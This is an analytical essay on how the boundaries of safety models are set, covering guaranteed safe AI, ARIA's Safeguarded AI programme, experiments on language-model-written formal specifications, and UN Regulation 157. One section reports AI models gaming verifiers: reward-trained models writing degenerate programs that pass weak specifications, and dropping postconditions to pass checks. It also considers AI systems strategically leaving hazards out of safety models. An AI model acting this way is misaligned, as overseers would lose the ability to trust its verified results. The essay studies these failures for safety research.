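# Fixed and self-chosen boundaries in safety models of AI systems

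## What a safety model leaves out, and who decides

A safety model is any model that engineers, firms or regulators use to judge whether a system is safe enough. It may be a set of equations, a simulation, a tree of possible failures with a probability on each branch, or a mixture of these. No such model covers everything. A model of a nuclear reactor may cover burst pipes and fires but not sabotage, and a model of a self-driving car may cover rain but not floods. A safety model's boundary separates what it represents from what it leaves out. Dangers outside the boundary add nothing to the calculated risk, so the choice of boundary can determine whether a system is approved.

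A safety model's boundary separates the hazards it covers from those it leaves out. A regulator or standards body can fix the boundary in advance for all applicants. Otherwise the modeller chooses it and justifies the choice. The modeller is usually the firm seeking approval, though it could also be an AI system that writes the model. Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors have faced the choice between fixed and chosen boundaries for decades. The choice is newer in AI, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, treat who decides which hazards to include as a question that any plan for regulators to assess AI safety arguments must address.

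### World models, specifications, verifiers and safety cases

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the work of checking an AI system's safety among three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. For a system that controls a power grid, it would predict the currents, temperatures and outages that result from a command such as opening a breaker. The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, such as a ceiling on the yearly chance of a blackout. The verifier is the procedure that checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model. It can produce anything from a record of tests to a mathematical proof.

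A safety proof holds only relative to the world model, so a proof that the controller never causes a blackout applies to the modelled grid. If the model leaves out hackers, the proof can be flawless and the real grid can still go dark. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every effect relevant to the specification, but they do not ask for a complete model of the world, since the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where people will use the system. Someone must therefore judge which effects are relevant, and that judgment sets the model's boundary.

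Elsewhere in AI research, "world model" usually means an internal representation that a system uses to interpret its environment and anticipate how it will change, as Zou (2026) describes in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. A robot can predict well even if the representation's assumptions and the limits of its validity are hidden, but engineers need to know both to justify a claim of safety. The world model in Dalrymple and colleagues' scheme is for the people who check the system.

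A safety case is a broader and older kind of argument, which uses structured reasoning and evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins and colleagues date its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and list cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that have since adopted it. The evidence could include a verified result about a world model, a test report, or an account of how staff handle faults. In the older industries, engineers could normally identify where the system ended. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) observes that traditional safety cases rely on well-specified boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and that generative and agentic AI systems, which produce content or act on their own over many steps, have the opposite properties.

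### How the boundary can decide the verdict

In this invented example, the grid controller must keep the chance of a serious failure in any one year at or below 1 in 10,000 (0.0001). Engineers have found four routes to such a failure and correctly estimated the probability of each.

| Route to a serious failure | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Equipment overload | 0.00002 |
| Faulty software update | 0.00003 |
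| Operator error | 0.00004 |
| **Sum without intrusion** | **0.00009** |
| Intrusion by an attacker | 0.0002 |
| **Sum with intrusion** | **0.00029** |

(Adding the chances slightly overstates the total, because two routes could occur in the same year, but the error is negligible with numbers this small.) A grid company that submits the first three routes passes with a tenth of the limit to spare. If it submits all four for the same controller, with equally accurate numbers, it fails because the total is nearly three times the limit.

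The omission may be innocent, since security may belong to another department or fall under another law. Even a careful public body can leave out the same kind of route as the grid company and still call its study "full-scope". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2022) uses that term for its risk study of a site with two reactors. The study covers all internal and external hazards and every mode of operation, but excludes terrorism and sabotage. The NRC states the exclusion in the abstract and rules out using the results for any decision about the plant, so nobody gained an approval through the omission.

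A safety model can also include every event on a path to harm but leave out a dependency between two of them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines a risk scenario as a logically ordered chain of events from a hazard, the source of the risk, to a harm. Analysts quantify such chains with an event tree, which starts at an initiating event and branches forward at each safeguard, or with a fault tree, which starts at the failure and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Suppose there is a 1-in-50 chance each year that an attacker obtains a working password, a 1-in-10 chance that monitoring misses the attacker, and a 1-in-10 chance that automatic protection fails to contain the damage. If the two safeguards are independent, the yearly chance of all three events is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002. But an attacker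 skilled enough to evade the monitoring may also know how to switch off the protection, in which case the last factor is 1 and the result is 0.002, ten times as high. Touzet and colleagues find that the published literature on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies.

### Left out, ruled out, or judged unlikely

A company can keep intrusion from causing a failing result in several ways that are easy to confuse. It can leave intrusion out of the model, so the total of 0.00009 doesn't account for it. It can assume that intrusion is impossible, for example because the control network has no outside connection. The total is still 0.00009, but the assumption is written down, and an inspector can check for a connection. Or it can give intrusion a low probability, perhaps 0.000005 a year. The total then rises to 0.000095, which still passes, and the inspector can ask where the probability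 came from.

Ruling out a route is a stronger commitment than it looks. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) argues that a risk assessment gives the probability of a hazard only if the assessment's main argument is correct. In the grid example, the three accepted routes leave a margin of 0.00001 under the limit. If the isolation argument is wrong, intrusion adds 0.0002, so a 5% chance of its being wrong uses up the margin (0.05 × 0.0002 = 0.00001). The company therefore has to be at least 95% sure that no forgotten modem or contractor's laptop breaks the isolation, though nobody would have asked how sure it was if it had simply left intrusion out of the model.

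Reactor analysts sort their omissions by what they knew at the time. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the NRC, describes contributors to risk that analysts knowingly leave out, for instance because no method exists for them; contributors they drop because they believe them negligible; and contributors that nobody has recognised, or that nobody agrees how to model, such as the effects of ageing or poor organisation. For a known gap, the remedy is to extend the model or run a bounding analysis, a deliberately pessimistic estimate meant to show that the missing item still would not matter. The grid company would have to bound intrusion at 0.00001 or less. The true figure is twenty times that, so an honest bounding analysis would have stopped the company from leaving intrusion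 out. Bounding analysis cannot help with a route that nobody has thought of, so for those Drouin and colleagues rely on other protections such as safety margins, which build in more room than the calculation seems to require.

### Where the line can run

Most arguments about boundaries are about which events to include. Even the four-route list for the grid leaves some out, such as solar storms, which drive currents through transmission lines and can destabilise a grid. *Screening of Other External Hazards* (Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of about 0.02 a year for a storm stronger than that of March 1989. If just one in 200 such storms led to a serious failure, solar storms alone would use up the whole limit.

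A safety model can leave out actors as well as events. It may include the operator's mistakes but not the attacker's plans, or assume that people's behaviour will stay constant when it will change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who grow more aggressive around automated cars once they are used to them, so that a safety record from the early days no longer applies. They suggest that a world model can specify a set of possible behaviours rather than predict what a person will do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe under each one.

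The time span a safety model covers is easy to overlook, but a guarantee weakens as the period grows. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a result proved over n steps holds in reality with probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is an hour and ε is 1 in 10,000, that lower bound is about 99.8% for a day and about 42% for a year. A company that models one day but runs the controller for a year has set a boundary, intentionally or not.

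A safety model's geographic boundary determines whose losses it counts. A model of a power grid might count losses only in the grid's own region, or also in a neighbouring region to which a fault spreads. The NRC's study of the two-reactor site used a wider boundary than the agency's studies of some thirty years earlier. It included the spent fuel stored on the site and accidents involving both reactors, neither of which the earlier studies had covered.

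A safety model can also leave out stages of a system's life. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, concentrate on the decision to deploy. The developer tests a finished model, finds nothing alarming and argues for release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. A safety case whose boundary is set at deployment leaves out the choice of training data and any harm the system does before release.

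A safety specification can also change what counts as a hazard. Feakins and colleagues cite a proposal that counts harm as catastrophic only if it is on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. They ask whether an AI system with a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once the expected damage passes that threshold.

### From a fixed boundary to a chosen one

At the fixed end, a regulator gives every applicant the same scenario set, a list of situations to model or test, and nothing outside it counts. A category rule is somewhat looser. It specifies what all modellers of one class of product or risk must include, but leaves the modelling to them. A regulator can also set the test for leaving something out and let applicants apply it. Fiely and colleagues describe one such test for American reactors, which lets analysts at older plants leave out an external hazard if it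 raises the yearly chance of core damage by less than one in a million.

In the middle of the range, the modeller draws the boundary but must defend it to someone who can reject it. Touzet and colleagues outline an arrangement in which regulators require developers to model risk using scenarios, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the results with tolerance thresholds set beforehand. The thresholds are fixed, but the developer decides much of what the model covers. Arrangements that require a minimum scope and make the modeller justify the rest also belong here. At the far end, the modeller chooses the boundary and no outsider checks it.

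The choice of which risks to model can follow explicit criteria. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that there are too many possible scenarios to model them all, and that not all of them need to be modelled. For cyber attacks, it narrows the candidates by historical data and plausibility, favours those in which the abilities of language models should matter most, adds a few novel ones, and has cyber experts validate the selection. These criteria are sensible but leave a lot of latitude, so two honest teams that followed them would probably end up with different lists.

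### Rigidity, coverage and gaming

Three measures help to compare arrangements along this range. The first is coverage, the share of the real routes to harm that lies inside the boundary. It can be counted by number of routes or by risk. The grid company that omits intrusion has covered three routes out of four but only 31% of the risk (0.00009 of 0.00029), and the second figure is the one that matters for safety. In real cases nobody has a full list of routes, so coverage has to be judged indirectly. The evidence can come from accidents at approved systems, sorted by whether the model had included the route, or from separate teams that model the same system and find routes the others missed.

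The drawback of a fixed boundary is that it cannot adapt to a new or unusual system. Evidence of this problem would be long delays for novel designs, exemptions that regulators grant repeatedly, official lists that omit dangers specific to a new design, and effort spent on dangers that hardly matter. Fiely and colleagues offer evidence of wasted effort. Because newer reactors have a lower baseline risk, the NRC's guidance sets a stricter threshold for dropping a hazard, on their reading about one in 100 million per year. Their rough estimate for meteorites is about six in 100 million, so analysts must study meteorites in detail at a new plant but may ignore them at an older one. They see no measurable benefit to the public in this. All five work for Westinghouse, which sells such reactors, and the rule has a better rationale than they allow. A hazard of just under one in a million, trivial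 at an old plant, would exceed the entire risk from internal events at the newer Westinghouse design they cite (about four in ten million). Even so, the extra analysis takes real effort, which is a drawback of the rule.

Gaming means obtaining a favourable verdict through permitted choices, without false data and without making the system safer. A company is gaming if it knows about intrusion but leaves it out because including it would put the total over the limit. If the company never thought of intrusion, it has a coverage problem instead, but the submitted figure is 0.00009 in both cases. Evidence of gaming therefore has to come from comparisons, such as whether modellers with a stake in approval report lower risks for the same system than those without, whether reported risks fall while accidents and losses stay the same, and whether results cluster just under the limit. Fixed boundaries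 can also be gamed, since a firm can tune its system to a published list of tests without making it safer in any other respect. Dalrymple and colleagues raise a similar worry about safety specifications, that a measure which tracks harm well in ordinary conditions can stop tracking it once someone optimises for the measure.

### The case for each side

A fixed boundary lets regulators compare systems. If every grid company must report on intrusion, a regulator can compare the totals and see which controller is safer. Where companies choose their own scope, a lower total may only mean that a company counted fewer dangers. A fixed boundary is also hard to manipulate, because the regulator sets it before anyone knows which applicant it will hurt, while a firm that sets its own has often already seen the results. And what counts as a danger to the public is partly for the public to decide. Dalrymple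 and colleagues think that collective deliberation should ideally settle the risk criteria in a specification. But tests designed for comparability can cover fewer situations. In the same authors' ranking of verifiers from level 0 to level 10, a standardised set of tests, comparable across systems, is at level 2, one level below tests that fill a template at random to cover more situations.

The argument for letting modellers choose the boundary is that they know things no one else does. The grid company knows about the old relay in the eastern substation, which no national list will mention. This gap in knowledge is wider for AI, because outside researchers often cannot examine a model's internal parameters, as Touzet and colleagues point out, and there is little history of failures from which to compile a list. Feakins and colleagues add that safety cases developed under regulators who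 set goals and let firms argue how they had met them. They object to a proposal to turn AI safety cases into standard rules, because the rules would be static, while safety cases are meant to change with the system. They also concede that there is a constant danger of "paper safety", in which the argument becomes paperwork that confirms what the firm had already decided.

The gap in knowledge between modeller and inspector is the best reason to let the modeller choose what to include, but it also makes that choice hard to check. An inspector who has never heard of remote access to breakers cannot put intrusion on a list, and will not notice if the company's submission leaves it out.

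## Guaranteed safe AI: world models scoped by their authors

Dalrymple and colleagues call their 2024 proposal guaranteed safe AI. A system qualifies if it comes with a quantitative guarantee of safety, which can be a formal proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computing time. Passing tests is not enough, because the testers may have missed a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users bypassed ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, even though it had gone through months of detailed evaluation.

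The definition of guaranteed safe AI sets three conditions. The safety specification must express society's criteria for acceptable risk, and the verifier's guarantee must be quantitative. The world model must cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err towards including too many possibilities. This last condition still leaves room for choice about the boundary, because the model need not be complete and the definition gives no test of which effects are relevant.

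### Who judges relevance

Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation on the risk criteria, but they propose no similar process for the world model. They do expect guaranteed safe AI to allow the same kind of oversight as other safety-critical industries, where the developer must state every assumption behind its safety claim and the regulator, or society at large, can then challenge those assumptions. On that account, the developer draws the world model's boundary and the regulator can object afterwards, but only to assumptions that the developer has written down.

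The formal definition in the paper's appendix is looser still. It describes a guaranteed safe system as four items: a policy π, the rule by which the AI picks its actions; a world model m, which returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next for each state of the world and each action; a specification ψ, which gives each pairing of policy and model a value between 0 and 1; and a verifier V, which computes or estimates that value. The system qualifies if V(π, m) falls within a permissible set. The definition doesn't require m to match reality. If a grid company wrote a model in which the power never fails, its controller would satisfy the definition. Dalrymple and colleagues plainly don't intend that, and their condition about relevant effects rules it out. But the verifier can't enforce that condition, because it has no information about the world beyond the model.

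The paper also sorts world models into six levels, according to how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Who writes it | How someone checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the code | – | – |
| 1 | A black-box simulator | AI, by learning from data | No check specified |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models | AI | Testers see whether it gives enough credence to models that people have made |
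| 3 | Probabilistic causal models | People or AI | Human domain experts audit them in full |
| 4 | Models of real phenomena that simplify the laws of physics | People, or possibly AI | Formal verification shows that the simplification is sound |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | – | – |

Dalrymple and colleagues think that engineers who build a model by hand will understand its assumptions best, and they cite aircraft controllers and self-driving cars as cases where engineers have built such models. They doubt that engineers can do this for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. For those systems, a language model might write the world model as a program, which would rank at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. AI would therefore write the model in the settings where experts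 would find it hardest to identify what the model leaves out.

A model's level indicates little about how much it covers. A level 4 model of a transformer, derived faithfully from physics, can leave out the attacker just as a level 1 simulator can. The level 2 test compares learned models with ones people have already made, so it will not reveal a danger that nobody has modelled. Level 5 removes the boundary but severely limits what can be verified. Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not whether an output causes a blackout, because that depends on the grid.

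### Why a narrow model is easier to pass

An author who wants a system to pass has a reason to prefer a narrow model. Let M be the set of environment behaviours that a world model allows, and call a controller safe relative to M if it meets the specification under every behaviour in M. Let N be a proper subset of M.

1. Suppose that someone has proved the controller safe relative to M.
2. Pick any behaviour in N. It is also in M.
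3. By the proof, the controller meets the specification under that behaviour.
4. The same goes for every other behaviour in N, so the controller is safe relative to N.

The reverse does not hold. Suppose N contains only ordinary grid faults, and M adds an attacker who opens breakers. A controller proven to prevent blackouts under every fault in N can still allow one under attack.

Probabilities follow the same pattern. If the guarantee is the worst failure probability across the set, adding a behaviour can only raise it or leave it unchanged. For the grid controller, adding intrusion turned a pass into a fail. At the extreme, N is empty, and every controller is safe because the model contains no behaviour under which it could fail. (The argument needs a small amendment if the model is a single probability distribution. Removing harmless situations from it then raises the calculated risk,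 since the dangerous ones make up a larger share of what is left. Removing the dangerous ones still lowers it.)

An author who cuts a behaviour from the set therefore never makes approval harder, and sometimes makes it possible. Authors can end up with a narrow model in good faith, since a smaller one is usually easier to write and verify. A planner can also exploit a model's omissions without anyone intending it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, note that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. In their hypothetical example, a robot's internal state has lost track of a hidden obstacle, so the model predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and the robot may have no time to stop. When a planner searches through thousands of plans, the ones that run into an unmodelled hazard score at least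 as well as the rest, and often better, because they leave out the extra steps needed to avoid it.

### Two devices against narrow models

Because a proof for a larger set also covers every smaller set within it, an author can deal with uncertainty by enlarging the set. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and intelligibly. If the set includes an operator who ignores alarms, the controller must cope with that operator, however rare such people are. The author still has to decide how large to make the set. A system that deserves approval can fail if the set is too large, and a dangerous system can pass if it is too small. There is also a practical limit, since no controller will pass if the set includes an operator who disconnects every substation on purpose.

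The paper also describes a requirement that penalizes narrow models. For models built on physics, whose theories are reliable only in certain domains, the safety specification can require the system to stay inside the domain where the model is valid. Leaving that domain then counts as a violation even if no harm follows. Suppose the grid company's model is accurate only while demand is below 40 gigawatts, and demand exceeds that on one day in a hundred. The company would otherwise gain by leaving the peak days out, but under this requirement every peak day is a violation, so the company has to extend the model or find a way to hold demand down.

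This works only for departures that the model can express. To prove that demand stays below 40 gigawatts, the verifier needs a model in which demand could go higher. If the model contains no attacker, no sequence of events in it leads to an attack, and the verifier can easily prove that the system never leaves its valid domain. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also want a monitor on the running system, which compares events with the model's predictions and hands control to a trustworthy backup if the two diverge. A monitor could notice breakers opening without a command, though by then the attack would have begun. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

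### What happens when language models write the specifications

The closest experimental evidence on how AI systems draw such boundaries comes from software. A formal specification for a program consists of a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs for each valid input. In one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, translating code from one programming language to another, the preconditions are part of the world model. A precondition is thus a small-scale version of such a boundary, and a proof of correctness does not cover inputs outside it.

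Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, tested whether language models can turn a plain description of a programming problem into a faithful specification. They took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-competition site, and gave six models access to a verifier so that they could revise their drafts. A specification counted as faithful only if it gave the right answer on every hidden test. Some of those tests were "hacks", inputs that competitors had devised to break one another's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8% of the problems. Other frontier models managed between 51.1% and 57.8%, and open-source models between 21.5% and 25.5%. Models often failed to specify problems that they could solve correctly in code. The hacks also exposed mistakes that the official tests had missed entirely, which suggests that people who are trying to break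 a system are good at finding what its author left out. (Newer models would presumably score higher.)

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate a precondition that is too narrow with a program that finds the first place a number occurs in a sorted list. One flawed specification covers only lists in which each number is larger than the one before it, so it excludes 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. A program could pass verification against this specification and still give wrong answers on every list with a repeated number.

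In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) found the same fault in a specification that a language model wrote for a Java program. The program swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The model's precondition excluded valid inputs such as "+" and "~". Its postcondition covered only lowercase letters and required only that the result be a capital letter, so a program that turned "b" into "Q" would have met it. The verifier accepted the specification.

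Their wider study ran six language models, with eleven prompting set-ups, on 782 Java programs. Most of the models were old, including the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Of the 14,187 specifications by language models that passed verification, 3,261 (23%) had no postcondition, so they passed without stating what the program should do. Misu and colleagues then tested the verified specifications, including those from two older tools that do not use language models. Only 35.6% both held on most valid runs of the program and rejected most wrong outputs.

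A world model must also describe how a system changes over time, and this seems harder for language models. TLA+ is a formal language for describing the states a system can be in and the steps between them. Companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google use it to check critical infrastructure, according to *SysMoBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written models of real computer systems. *TLA+-Bench* (2026) asked language models to write TLA+ models from plain descriptions, then ran a program that checks every reachable state for the required properties. The strongest model was correct 16% of the time, or 26% when given the names the checking program expected. Open models were correct at most 1% of the time. All of them wrote valid TLA+ far more often than correct TLA+. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because grading the same set of answers under different rules lowered the share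 marked correct from 10% to 1.7%.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined why faulty programs sometimes pass verification against generated specifications. Some specifications are weak, meaning too loose to catch the fault. Others are misled, meaning that the language model treated the program's mistake as intended behaviour and wrote it into the specification. Misled specifications accounted for over half of the wrong approvals for each of the three language models tested, and 81.82% for GPT-5.5. Verification rejected faulty programs much more often than it approved them. Still, the result is a warning for safety models generally, because an author who studies a system in order to model it may copy the system's flaws into the safety model.

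### Error, reward and strategy

Most of these failures look like mistakes. If language models were shrinking specifications to get programs approved, their errors should tend towards narrow preconditions and weak postconditions. Agarwal and colleagues found errors in both directions. Some specifications accepted wrong outputs, which makes approval easier, but others rejected correct outputs or left out assumptions about the input, which makes approval harder.

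The missing postconditions in Misu and colleagues' study are harder to interpret. Two of the three families of prompts let the model revise its specification up to ten times in response to the verifier, and about a third of the specifications that passed had no postcondition (33.5% and 35.7%). In the other family, which allowed only three revisions, the figure was 2.6%. The model may have removed postconditions as it repeatedly tried to satisfy the verifier, since deleting a demanding clause is an easy way to pass. But the prompts also differed in other respects, so the comparison can't establish that the extra revisions were the cause.

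Training can create the same pressure. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a language model that earned a reward whenever a verifier accepted its program. The model soon settled on short, repetitive programs that satisfied the specification without doing the intended task, in some cases by calling a helper function that already contained the answer. The verifier was right to accept these programs because the specifications were too weak to rule them out. The model was gaming a boundary that someone else had drawn, since the weak specifications apparently came from the training data. Fixing a specification in advance does not help much if the specification is poor.

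When the language model also writes the specification, it can earn the reward even more easily. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, gives no reward for a postcondition that is always true or a precondition that is always false. A precondition that is always false admits no inputs, so every program passes, just as every controller is safe relative to an empty set of behaviours. Without this rule, an empty specification that passes could score higher than a meaningful one that fails, and training might teach the model to prefer the empty one. The designers anticipated this risk but did not report seeing it happen. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) instead gives the model a specification, which it must return unchanged with its program and proof. A check catches any clause that the model has weakened, strengthened, dropped or added.

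None of these experiments observed a strategic omission, in which an AI recognises a danger and leaves it out to obtain a pass, but they were not designed to detect one. In Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark, for example, a lenient specification gained the AI nothing, because hidden tests determined its score. A direct experiment would have an AI write two models of the same system, one with a reward for approval and one without, and ask it separately which dangers it knew of. If the rewarded model left out dangers that the AI could list when asked, that would be good evidence of strategic omission. A regulator would have reason to worry even without such evidence, because training on approval could lead an AI to write narrow models without knowing that it was leaving anything out.

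### Can anyone model the real environment well enough?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI, among them Andrew Dickson in 2024, object that nobody can model real environments well enough to support such guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by an appropriate amount. An imprecise model can still support a proof, even if it specifies only that electricity demand will stay between 20 and 40 gigawatts. They also argue that an AI system can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably. If a system can do that, they think it reasonable to assume that people can build sufficiently accurate world models. They add that every approach to AI safety depends on some assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

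These replies address the model's accuracy better than its scope. A range of 20 to 40 gigawatts can account for uncertainty about demand because demand is in the model, but an allowance for things missing from the model needs a number that nobody knows how to estimate. The argument from dangerous AI is also incomplete, because a system planning an attack needs to predict only one route to harm, while a proof of safety has to cover all of them. Making assumptions explicit is an advantage, but it doesn't help with hazards the author never thought of.

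Formally verified software has a mixed security record. In a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, verified components, including the core of the seL4 operating system, withstood sustained attack by professional testers, even on a manned helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They propose to extend verification to the sensors and processors, which moves the boundary outward.

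Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, would extend the boundary much further. He argues that AI can do unforeseen harm in the social world as much as in the physical one, so a world model used to veto harmful outputs has to forecast how people will respond. Such forecasts might add little to a grid controller's world model, but they would add most of what matters to a chatbot's, and it is far from clear how anyone would show that the chatbot's model was adequate.

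Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* would require anyone deploying a system that relies on a learned model of its environment to show, before trusting the system, that the model is valid for the intended use. They would have to state what the model must represent for that use and where it stops being reliable. According to the post, a rigid regime would be premature while the technology and the science of evaluating it are still changing. That is a fair argument against a detailed official list, but the proposal leaves the deployer to decide what the intended use requires.

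### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan, in which AI systems and human experts would together build a "gatekeeper" that let an autonomous AI act only within agreed limits. AI assistants would help write the world models, aiming for levels 2 to 4, and teams of people would have to audit these models because the whole guarantee would rest on them.

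The plan avoided the hardest modelling problems by limiting itself to applications that were scientifically well understood and predictable in principle, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain. The safety specifications were also to concentrate on harm that might arise from within the system. This is a sensible way to start a research programme, but it also sets a boundary, since an outside attacker would not be the main concern.

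In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple announced that he had stopped the selection of a team to develop specialised AI for writing and verifying models. General-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought that many of the capabilities he needed would soon arrive without ARIA's help. The programme would instead expand its toolkit for mathematical modelling and proof to cover software, hardware and systems of several AI agents. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose equipment increasingly communicates over the internet.

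In May 2026 a second thesis replaced the first. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, reports that £18 million once earmarked for machine learning has gone to the toolkit. She also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Intrusion, once a peripheral concern, is now central to the programme. Modelling it requires someone to set another boundary by specifying what the attacker can and cannot do.

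In the second thesis, Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people need to understand and audit carefully. The programme is therefore funding tools that would show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, in the hope that a small human team could oversee a much larger number of AI agents. It also treats as unsolved how a regulator could rely on a proof that a company produced, since the regulator needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question.

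If AI supplies both the models and the counterexamples, the audit may miss the same things the author missed. When Agarwal and colleagues had a language model judge the specifications in their benchmark, it missed 26% of the failures that their tests caught. Having several independent authors model the same system might expose more omissions, but someone would still have to decide which differences mattered. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Under its plans, the people and AI systems that write each world model decide its scope, subject to any problems the auditors notice.

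## Automated driving: prescribed scenarios and declared operating conditions

Vehicle regulators fix some boundaries far more precisely than anyone has yet done for AI, sometimes to hundredths of a second. They leave much of the boundary to manufacturers, who declare where and when an automated car will drive. A single approval can therefore depend on both fixed and chosen boundaries.

The best example of fixed boundaries is UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer, brake and accelerate within a motorway lane for long periods without driver input. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it.

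### The collisions that Regulation 157 covers

The amended version of the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) starts from a general rule that an active system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Competent engineers could disagree about what that covers, so the regulation also defines particular situations in which the car must avoid a crash. Its most exact definition is for cut-ins, where a slower vehicle moves from a neighbouring lane into the space ahead of the car.

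The test uses the time to collision, which is the gap between the two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. The relevant moment is when the other vehicle's nearest front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The automated car must avoid a collision if, at that moment,

time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference between the two vehicles' speeds in metres per second. In plain numbers, the threshold is v divided by 12, plus 0.35 seconds. For a closing speed of 10 metres a second it is 0.83 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds.

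The formula fits a car that takes 0.35 seconds to start braking and then slows by 6 metres a second every second. With a closing speed of 10 metres a second:

1. The gap shrinks by 3.5 metres before the brakes act (10 × 0.35).
2. The car then needs 1.67 seconds to slow to the other vehicle's speed (10 / 6). The closing speed averages 5 metres a second over that time, so the gap shrinks by a further 8.3 metres.
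3. The car therefore needs a gap of 11.8 metres, which is 1.18 seconds at the original closing speed.

Under the cut-in rule, an automated car must not hit a vehicle that cuts in and leaves a gap of 12 metres, but the rule doesn't apply if the gap is 11 metres.

| Closing speed | Threshold time to collision | Gap at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
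| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 2.02 s | 40.3 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 2.85 s | 85.5 m |

Unlike a list of tests, an inequality like this applies to every combination of gap and closing speed, so a manufacturer can't prepare for five published cases and neglect the ones in between. It also makes approvals comparable, since inspectors in Germany and Japan would reach the same verdict on the 12-metre gap.

### What lies outside the formula

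Two more conditions limit the cut-in duty. The other vehicle must keep a constant speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the measurement. The rule therefore excludes a driver who swerves in and then brakes, and one who emerges from behind a lorry half a second before the measurement, although both situations occur on motorways and are harder to handle than the cases it covers.

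The assumed braking rate also matters. On a dry road, many cars can brake at about 9 metres per second squared. With the same 0.35-second delay and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, such a car needs a gap of only 9.1 metres to avoid a collision. Between 9.1 and 11.8 metres, it could avoid the crash but is not required to under the formula. On a wet road that allows only 5 metres per second squared, the car would need 13.5 metres, so at 12 metres it could not avoid the collision by braking alone, even though it would be required to avoid it. The regulation deals with this indirectly, by requiring the system to adapt its speed to the weather.

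The other defined situations have similar limits. The car must avoid a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and left less than the minimum following distance (26.7 metres for a passenger car at 60 km/h). It must also avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, if the car is going no faster than 60 km/h and would hit the person within 0.2 metres of its centre line. When the car is going faster than 60 km/h, the system need only have strategies to reduce the chance of hitting a pedestrian. The regulation includes the pedestrian case even though it confines these systems to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists, evidently because its drafters did not expect the ban to keep everyone off the road.

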